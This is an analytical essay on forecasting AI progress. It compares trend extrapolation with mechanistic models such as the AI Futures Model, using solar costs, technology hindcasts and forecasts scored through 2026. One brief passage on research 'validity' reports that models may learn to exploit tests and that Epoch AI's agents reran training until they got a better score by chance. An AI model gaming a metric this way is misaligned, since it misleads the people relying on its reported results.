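
Most such models include Wright's law, under which each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by a fixed percentage. As solar panels get cheaper, the simulated economy installs more of them, which lowers their cost again. Many models also assume that investors foresee the falling costs. Without limits, a model may therefore switch to solar power faster than anyone could build it. To prevent that, modellers set a maximum rate of deployment and a floor below which costs can't fall.

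A simple example shows how much these limits matter. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by 20%. If production grows 44% a year, the average for solar output over three decades, cumulative production doubles just over five times in ten years and the cost falls by 69%. If the modeller caps growth at 15% a year, cumulative production doubles only twice and the cost falls by 36%. A floor at half the starting cost would limit the fall to 50%, however much production grows.

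Actual solar costs repeatedly fell below the floors set in the models. Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for such floors and think excessive limits are probably an important cause of the errors. Both kinds of limit push projected costs upwards, so the errors don't cancel out. A forecast published in 2010 used the mechanism itself, Wright's law, without these limits and came far closer to the 2020 cost than any of the energy models did.

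The comparison is somewhat unfair because Way and colleagues tested their method on past data by giving it the amount of solar power that the world later installed, while the energy models had to project both deployment and cost. The modelers also call their outputs projections rather than forecasts, because the results depend on assumptions about policy. But even in the scenarios with the strongest climate policies and the fastest innovation, projected costs were well above the real ones. The models did better on mature technologies such as fossil fuels.

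Solar power is therefore hard to use as evidence that simple trends beat mechanistic models. Wright's law links costs to production and so includes an input, while a plain trend depends only on time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two across many technologies and finds that their errors usually have the same sign and a similar size. This is expected when production grows exponentially, because cumulative production then also grows at a steady rate and the two methods give similar forecasts. The forecasts diverge only when production growth slows, because Wright's law then predicts slower progress and the plain trend doesn't, although Way and colleagues mention some evidence that progress continues at its old pace.

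As long as compute keeps growing steadily, an AI forecasting model that depends on compute and a trend curve that ignores it can be equally accurate. Forecasters therefore can't use past accuracy to decide which to trust after 2028, when compute growth may slow.

### How errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested simple extrapolation on 53 technologies, including transistors, beer, wind turbines and DNA sequencing. For every possible starting date in each technology's history, they used only the data available then to forecast the cost in each later year, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

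Each forecast took the average yearly change over the previous five years and extended it. Farmer and Lafond treated the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with a steady drift, so a good or bad year shifts all later costs permanently. In that model, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes, is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from random shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from estimating the slope from limited data, and this error grows with every year of extrapolation. The table gives both terms for m = 5. The last column is the square root of their total, relative to the value for a one-year forecast.

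| Years ahead | Later shocks | Error in the slope | Typical error relative to one year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 9.1 |

These errors are on a logarithmic scale. If a one-year forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 1.2, a ten-year forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 2.5 and a 20-year forecast by a factor of more than five. Error in the slope accounts for most of the total error once a forecast covers a longer period than the data behind it. If AI progress has followed a new, faster trend since 2024, a forecaster in late 2026 has less than three years of data on it, so this is already true of any forecast beyond 2029.

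The actual squared errors were about twice as large as the basic formula predicts, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the formula matched the errors well over the whole 20 years. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was some evidence that progress was slightly slower than forecast. The trend sometimes changed suddenly, but these changes weren't large or common enough to ruin the forecasts.

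This is good evidence for extrapolation, but it depends partly on hindsight. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant decline over their full history. These included nuclear power, crude oil and petrol. A forecaster at the time wouldn't have known which technologies to leave out. About three-quarters of the remaining 53 are chemicals and metals. Many of the chemical records end in 1972 because they come from a book published that year, so they don't cover the oil crisis that began in 1973 and made many chemicals more expensive.

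The same paper also extrapolates solar output, with much less success than its extrapolation of cost. It finds that solar power could provide 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 solar provided about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity was only about a fifth of the energy people used. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential. Growth in output did slow, although cost stayed on its trend, so success in extrapolating one trend doesn't mean that another can be extrapolated as well, even within the same industry.

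### Forecasts of AI since 2024

The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd's own forecasts, many made for a forecasting panel in August 2025, predicted faster progress than most, but his worst misses were also underestimates.

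| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
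| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI agents, to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027, partly from a belief that AI would find genuinely new insights much harder than difficult problems with known answers. Like a cost floor in an energy model, that belief assumed a plausible limit, but the limit did not hold AI back for long.

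Progress matched some forecasts and fell short of others. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Company leaders were too optimistic. Todd calls their error small because what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months, but taking three times as long is a large error for a forecast of takeoff speed.

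Todd gives two main reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread benchmark scores. Early on, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a low score can climb very quickly. Extending the faster trend would have worked better, and neither mistake came from trusting a trend too much.

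But forecasters couldn't have known from the general record of extrapolation to rely on the recent trend. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to 16 years. With AI, including older data lowered the forecasts. To choose the recent trend, forecasters had to judge why progress had sped up and whether that cause would last.

Forecasts made only about a year ahead look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median survey forecasts were close to the results on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasters were less accurate on OSWorld, a test of computer use, where they expected 60% and AI scored 72.6%, and on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where they expected 62% and AI scored 82%. Both forecasts were again too low, but "almost everyone" overstates how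 many forecasters got it wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were equally accurate overall. It scored 38 forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks.

Like Todd, Cotra compromised between an old trend and a new one. On 14 January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured 50% time horizon at about five hours, Cotra forecast the figure for the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. Steady exponential growth to 24 hours would have brought the horizon to 12 hours in late July, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February.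 Within weeks Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end horizon would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

The exact size of the miss is unknown because METR's longest task takes about 30 hours. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd inferred a horizon of around 40 hours for Claude Mythos Preview from its score on Anthropic's capability index. Naam's reconstruction for the best model in September was lower, at 26.7 hours. At the growth rate since 2023, Naam's figure would reach about 50 hours by the end of the year, which is above the 80th percentile of Cotra's first forecast but half of the revised guess. The first forecast was probably too low, and Cotra may have given too much weight to a single, very uncertain measurement when revising it.

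Forecasters who had a specific reason to expect a slowdown have done worse so far. The S-curve fitted to METR's data proved wrong within months, and progress didn't slow when the article that attributed the recent acceleration to reinforcement learning predicted it would. It is too early to test the forecast that scarcer compute will slow progress.

### Forecasting a level and forecasting an acceleration

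Nearly all of these forecasts predict the level a curve will reach in a few years, whereas a forecast of fast takeoff predicts that the growth rate will rise. In 1994 the population curve gave almost exactly the right level but twice the right growth rate, so success at predicting levels should not be treated as evidence that a forecast of rising growth rates will succeed.

The same caution applies to AI 2027's record. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in that scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It even underestimated revenue, forecasting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But the scenario's rapid acceleration begins in 2027, once AI takes over most of the research. Its accuracy so far supports its authors' judgment about near-term progress but barely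 tests the equations and guesses behind their takeoff forecast.

Growth rates can fall or rise, as when population growth slowed and AI progress sped up after 2023. Farmer and Lafond cite studies which found that computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so the exponential trend of Moore's law may hold only for spans of about 50 years or less. Neither extrapolation nor mechanistic modelling has much of a track record of predicting when growth rates will change. Cotra forecast one such change directly in January, giving a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research by the end of 2026. METR's October assessment makes this look very unlikely, but if it doesn't happen, that will be almost no evidence against a 10% forecast.

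None of the 53 technologies could do its own research, so the rarity of abrupt accelerations among them may not carry over to AI. Population is the closest analogy to AI among these cases, because more people produced more ideas and better technology, which supported still more people. The hyperbola fitted nearly 2,000 years of population estimates, but growth began to slow about ten years after the paper appeared. This one case can't establish how often feedback loops break down, or whether an AI loop would break down in a similar way.

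These cases are a biased sample. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the 1960 paper's theatrical presentation, with its fixed date for doomsday, made the analysis memorable. A duller curve that failed just as badly would probably have been forgotten. Solar power became a standard example because the energy models' forecasts were so far off. Nuclear power could illustrate the opposite error. Farmer and Lafond note that expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Capturing and storing carbon dioxide hasn't become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, according to Way and colleagues. Farmer is an author of both the solar comparison and the hindcasts, so the two studies aren't independent.

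Todd's results have a related weakness. Benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue all rose during the same 18 months, for many of the same reasons. A forecaster who was too pessimistic about AI in general would have underestimated all of them, so a dozen misses are little more evidence than one. Farmer and Lafond reduced this problem by pooling technologies from different industries and periods, and by scoring every forecast their method could have made, not just the memorable ones.

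An upward bend in the capability trend wouldn't be enough to confirm a takeoff forecast either. Cotra suggests that METR's time horizon could soon rise very steeply because long projects, such as a month of programming, are easier to split up than short ones, such as an hour spent on one error. An AI that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks might manage much longer projects by dividing them among copies of itself. Its time horizon would then rise sharply without a comparable gain in underlying ability.

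Scoring predictions of the growth rate itself, on several measures and at short intervals, would provide better evidence. The four paths that fit METR's estimate for Anthropic contain the same total progress but end the year at very different speeds, so such predictions could distinguish between them. A forecaster who expects acceleration to compound could publish the pace they expect in each coming half-year and the result that would count as a failure.

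## Combining a trend with a mechanistic model

Few forecasters rely on a single method. The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model, for example, simulates AI research using measured trends for some parameters and estimates by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and, more recently, Brendan Halstead for the rest. They have revised their forecasts several times since December 2025 and explained why, so outsiders can see how much of each change came from new data and how much from the equations.

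### How the AI Futures Model works

The model describes a feedback loop at a leading AI company. More effective compute makes AI better at coding, which lets the company run experiments sooner. It also improves AI's research taste, so each experiment yields more progress. Research taste here means skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The experiments improve the company's algorithms, though new ideas get harder to find. Better algorithms and a projected supply of chips then raise effective compute further.

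The forecasters track several milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is, roughly, an AI good enough that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at almost all intellectual work.

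Until AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone, the forecast depends mostly on how quickly coding is automated. The original version estimated this from the trend in METR's time horizon. The forecasters guessed the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, then used the trend to estimate how much effective compute AI would need to reach it. Because the horizon in the model depends on effective compute rather than the date, slower chip growth delays the milestone and help from AI brings it forward.

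Beyond that point, faster coding adds less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments, and research taste becomes the main source of acceleration. The forecasters measure taste in standard deviations among human researchers. By August 2026, Kokotajlo's central estimate was that AI gains 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, and Lifland's was 2.3. Both assumed that the best researcher gets about four times as much from each experiment as the median one. The group had little direct data on AI's research taste, so they originally estimated its rate of improvement from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures.

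Whether progress accelerates itself depends on whether improvements in taste outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the December 2025 version, with Lifland's central estimates, each doubling of AI's research speedup would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. Successive doublings got quicker in 38% of simulations. Takeoff could still be fast in the others because the company's compute kept growing.

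The same version put the superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, in December 2031, five years later than the accelerating curve in the AI 2027 model had. Revised parameter estimates explained about one of those years, and slower projected growth in compute and staff explained another. The other three came from how the new model handles research. Including experiment compute added one year, and reducing AI's effect on research before it can do all the coding added two. The old model had in effect assumed that ideas never get harder to find. A mechanistic model can therefore move a forecast by years even if the trend it starts from stays the same.

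### Trends as anchors

The table shows each forecaster's median date for the Automated Coder, after adjustments for things the model leaves out.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute the April change mainly to faster progress in coding. New models had stayed on METR's steeper trend since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

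On a plain exponential, going from a one-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 11 doublings, or 60 months at the old rate and 44 at Kokotajlo's new one. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate. Opus 4.6 influenced both estimates, despite the wide error range on its measured horizon. Kokotajlo may have judged the model partly on real work, which would be separate evidence. But if he relied on the same benchmark result, he counted it twice.

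By August the forecasters wanted to depend less on time horizons. Nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other anchors, coding uplift and revenue. Coding uplift, U, is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extrapolate U − 1:

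time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(U at Automated Coder − 1) / (U now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These estimates give 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, and a date of May 2028.

This anchor has a clearer endpoint than the time horizon, but its starting point is uncertain. In April, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4. A METR trial had found 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting the same calculation from 4 gives September 2027, and starting from 1.2 gives May 2029.

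The forecasters used the Epoch Capabilities Index to forecast revenue. A leading company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by 15 points a year. At that pace, using the index gives the same forecast as extrapolating tenfold annual revenue growth, so it changes the forecast only if capability growth speeds up or slows down. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow soon, and their central estimates were five- to sevenfold a year.

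Each forecaster weighted the three anchors, and the model mixed the results. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave "basically the same answer, independently", which made him slightly more confident. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been biased towards parameters that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before setting the uplift parameters.

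The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three anchors feed the same equations and use the same projections of chips and staff, and one person chose the parameters for each set. Horizons, uplift and revenue also rose together, partly because the same models raised all three. If each method has a typical error of 12 months, averaging the three reduces it to 7 months when the errors are independent, but only to 11 months when they have a correlation of 0.8.

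Kokotajlo also moved the August forecast one month earlier because of a fourth method, which compares real events with the AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) originally found that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and taking the median gave 84%. By August their estimate of 75% implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027. The comparison includes AI's effect on research, so it isn't fully independent of the uplift anchor. It also depends on which predictions the forecasters include. Naam puts the task horizon at 80% reliability in AI 2027 at 111 times the one OpenAI reported for its own work.

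The August revision also corrected a more direct kind of double-counting. Earlier versions had treated the current pace of progress as if humans alone had produced it, then added AI's contribution. If the horizon doubles every four months and AI already makes progress 1.2 times as fast, each doubling would take 4.8 months without AI. Applying the 1.2-fold speedup to the four-month figure counts it twice and gives 3.3 months. The error was small while AI helped only a little, but it would have grown with AI's contribution.

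Another correction made the predicted takeoff slower. In the earlier model, better algorithms improved AI immediately, but a company has to train a new system to benefit from many of them. The August version simulates the leading company's training runs, which reduces the chance of a very fast takeoff. Halstead also suspected that real research has other similar delays. In a quarter of Halstead's simulations, the time from Automated Coder to TED-AI can't be less than six months.

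### The November surprise

Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI had sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. The figure is consistent with 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74.

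Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the three sets, the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. Kokotajlo himself had given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. Now all the forecasters expected one in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. They named METR's report as the largest single reason.

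The low probability depends on reading METR's estimate as 1.7. Applying the same 80% share to the ends of METR's plausible range, 1.3 and 3, gives 1.2 and 2.4. If Tadepalli is right that extra research compute caused much of the acceleration, AI's direct share is 44% and its contribution is only about 1.4-fold. The model projects compute separately and doesn't increase it when AI makes experiments more valuable, so matching the model to 1.7 without that extra compute means overstating what AI labour can do.

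Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in both the parameters and the structure of the model, but they call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. Halstead had already mentioned one possible explanation in August. The model's projections of compute and staff dated from December 2025, and Halstead expected more investment in compute than was projected. The projections also didn't fully account for rumours that companies could still make easy gains in pretraining, the initial stage of training. Such gains could have raised the total speedup without any help from AI, so they explain the miss only if METR overestimated AI's contribution. If AI really did cause a 1.7-fold speedup, the model was probably wrong about coding, taste or the effect of either on research. These explanations have very different implications for 2027, because correcting an old projection of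 compute need not strengthen the feedback.

### Filtering the simulations

The forecasters next kept the model and its parameter ranges unchanged, but discarded simulated paths that did not match the 1.7-fold speedup. Each simulation draws a value for every uncertain parameter and computes the resulting path. With Kokotajlo's parameters, fewer than 4% of paths would have reached 1.7 by November. The forecast after November therefore comes only from an unusual group of paths.

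In the remaining paths, the median date for a SAR is February 2027. On the median path, AI research taste matches the median human researcher's by September 2026. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median and taste improves by three standard deviations per year of progress at the old pace, doubling that pace closes the gap in six months, by March 2027. Further automation would close it sooner.

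The filter can be checked against measurements of taste that it did not use. Halstead reported in August that Claude Opus 5 had matched expert humans in preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, but only on tasks with verifiable answers. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested made poor decisions on open-ended research. A median researcher's taste by September is therefore plausible for tasks with verifiable answers but doubtful for open-ended research.

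Filtering also carries the forecasters' assumptions about one stage of takeoff into the next. In December 2025, 17% of simulations had feedback from taste at least as strong as in the AI 2027 model. Among the simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had stronger feedback than that model. The share was higher partly because the forecasters had specified that AI that improves quickly at coding also tends to improve quickly at taste. Kokotajlo wasn't sure at the time that an early start to takeoff makes a fast one more likely. If it doesn't, METR's observation is weaker evidence about what happens after full automation than the filtered simulations suggest.

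The forecast became slower when Lifland and colleagues added an earlier observation, requiring the simulations to also show a 1.2-fold speedup from AI in May 2026. This was because most paths that reached 1.7 in November had risen more steeply than a path starting from 1.2 in May. Suppose the speedup minus 1 grows exponentially. Going from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November means doubling every 3.3 months, and at that rate progress becomes five times as fast in July 2027. A path that started from 0.05 in May would double every 1.6 months and reach the same speed in March 2027. Both paths have the same value in November, so the forecast depends heavily on the May estimate, even though that estimate is uncertain.

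The filter is also only as reliable as the observation. Suppose 4% of simulations are fast, and METR was five times as likely to obtain its result in a fast world as in a slow one. The chance of a fast world then rises from 4% to 17%, or to 45% if the result was 20 times as likely. Discarding every slow path amounts to assuming that METR could not have obtained its result in a slow world. METR's wide range and guess about causation don't justify that much confidence. The forecasters did allow for some doubt, since their final dates were later than the filtered median.

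They compared the filtered model with several simpler calculations.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered on a 1.7-fold speedup in November | February 2027 |
| Linear growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's research uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how much of each task AI automates | late 2027 |
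| A simple model by Davidson, assuming a software explosion | during 2027 |
| Exponential growth in labour uplift reported by staff | mid-2028 |

The calculations based on taste, automation data and reported labour uplift leave out further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. But they don't separately confirm a fast takeoff, because most depend on recent data from Anthropic, and one version of the calculation based on the capability index uses the same staff reports as the last row. Davidson's model assumes the explosion whose likelihood is in dispute.

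The automation data are a particularly uncertain guide to a SAR. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that automating tasks doesn't automate the whole research process, because people may still have to do the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks. He points to software companies where AI writes nearly all the code. They release software somewhat faster but still need engineers, and it is unclear how much users have benefited. If he is right, Anthropic's task-automation curve could approach 100% without AI being able to replace the company's researchers.

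Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier but thinks many people are overreacting to one report after giving too little weight to what the companies had been saying for months. A forecaster who had already taken those statements into account would have been less surprised by METR's result and changed their forecast less.

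### When one kind of judgment improves slowly

Because the model treats research taste as one ability, it can't represent AI that becomes excellent at some kinds of judgment and stays poor at others. *AI Takeoff*, by the forum user ronbodkin (2026), presents a variant that splits taste in two. Its researchers run small experiments, then try the best result at full scale. "Transfer" is the share of the gain from the small experiments that remains at full scale. "Validity" is how well the measured gain reflects what the researchers want, such as a more useful or inventive model.

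An AI company can train models directly for transfer, because it learns whether a small result held up as soon as it runs the large experiment. Training for validity is harder, because a model may score higher by learning to exploit the test, and finding this out may take months of real-world use. Epoch AI's agents similarly repeated training runs until they got a better score by chance.

In his variant, Ron Bodkin assumes that transfer improves by three standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, as taste does in the AI Futures Model, but that validity improves by only 0.5. The variant then predicts TED-AI in February 2029. If validity also improves by three, the date moves to June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July. Slower improvement in this one skill thus extends the wait from 7 months to 27, counting from the variant's publication in November 2026.

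Both rates are guesses. Validity may improve faster than Bodkin assumes if companies find better ways to train it, or if AI becomes good at noticing flawed measures. But the usual capability curves can't distinguish the two versions, because they come mostly from tests with clear scores. AI that improves only at transfer could for some time follow the same curve as AI that improves at both. Repeated tests of open-ended research would be more informative, especially if human experts judged the results without knowing which came from AI.

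The variant has its own boundary condition, because it projects that compute will grow about 180% a year regardless of AI progress. Bodkin considers this reasonable for about two years, provided the market doesn't crash. If that growth slowed sooner, even the June 2027 version would probably be too early.

### Questions that a curve can't answer

Forecasters can also use a mechanistic model to estimate what would happen if a company changed its behaviour. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. A curve plotted against time has no term for such a delay, so it gives a forecaster no basis for deciding whether to move the whole curve six weeks later or leave it where it was. The AI Futures Project used its model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s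 “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The effect can be so small because research continues while the training run is delayed. If algorithms improve threefold a year, six weeks of research makes them about 13% more efficient, so the model is better when the company does train it. The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks.

A delay that applies to every new model has a larger effect than a single delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's takeoff model to study a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it in their own research. They found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days, and that the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted would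 postpone it by 37. The effect is still only a few months because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These estimates depend on where the model assumes progress comes from. If much of it comes in jumps when a company trains a much larger AI model, delaying that training could slow progress by more than two or three days. A waiting period could also matter more than Gould and Bostock found if the previous AI model is far behind the new one. Nobody has tested either estimate, and the underlying model had just badly underestimated AI's effect on research. The comparison between a single delay and a repeated wait is probably more reliable than the estimated number of days, because it depends less on the strength of the feedback.

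### Averaging separate forecasts

Forecasters can also average forecasts from people who model AI differently. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. The average is above 35%, a reasonable summary for someone who trusts both equally.

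Mixing Kokotajlo's and Erdil's full probability distributions would make more sense than averaging their dates, because a mixture keeps both possibilities. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Neither considers the midpoint, around 2033, the most likely date, and it may not fit either account of how AI progresses. The AI Futures Project mixes the distributions from its three anchors, but a mixture can't correct an assumption that all the forecasts share.

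The opinions may not be independent either. Kokotajlo adopted a longer doubling time for coding uplift in August partly out of respect for the views of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, and also used Greenblatt's private estimate of labour uplift. Greenblatt helped Cotra with modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland gave her comments, before she published the calculation in which superintelligence arrives within a year. Consulting other experts probably improves each forecast, but it also means that an average of Cotra's, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts counts some of Greenblatt's opinions several times. Asking forecasters for their estimates before they talk to one another would reduce this problem, but they would still have seen the same charts.

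### Naming the signs of a constraint in advance

A forecaster can make a combined forecast easier to test by specifying what would count against it. Kokotajlo partly did this in December 2025 by saying that AI revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for earlier automation dates, and growth of twofold or less would be evidence for later ones. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew more than sevenfold in the ten months to September 2026, well above the higher threshold. The test was useful because Kokotajlo chose the numbers beforehand, but it concerned the date of automation and couldn't show whether research would accelerate afterwards.

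Telling whether a constraint has begun to bind requires comparing two quantities. The table lists some comparisons that follow from the models and experiments on AI research.

| Possible constraint | What to compare | Sign that it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute | Labour uplift and the speed of algorithmic progress | Uplift doubles, but algorithms improve much less than 1.5 times as fast |
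| Hard-to-measure judgment | Scores on well-defined tasks and on open-ended research | The first keep rising while the second barely change over several models |
| Generation time | The speed of research and the time between major training runs | Research speeds up, but the time between runs stops falling |
| Chip supply | Growth in research compute and in capability | Both slow at about the same time |

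The figure of 1.5 is rounded from Greenblatt's formula. Smaller gains would suggest that labour and compute are harder to substitute than the formula assumes, though ideas becoming harder to find could have a similar effect. Looking at several signs together would help distinguish the two explanations. For example, the list of ideas that researchers lack the resources to test should grow if experiments are the bottleneck and shrink if researchers are running out of ideas.

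Most of the necessary data are private. Companies could reduce this problem by publishing ratios, such as the growth of research compute since the previous quarter, instead of absolute figures. Forecasters would also need to fix their thresholds before seeing the results. The AI Futures Model has so many adjustable parameters that it can be made to fit almost any single observation afterwards, so its next forecasts for the pace of research will be a better test than the filtered version's fit to November 2026.
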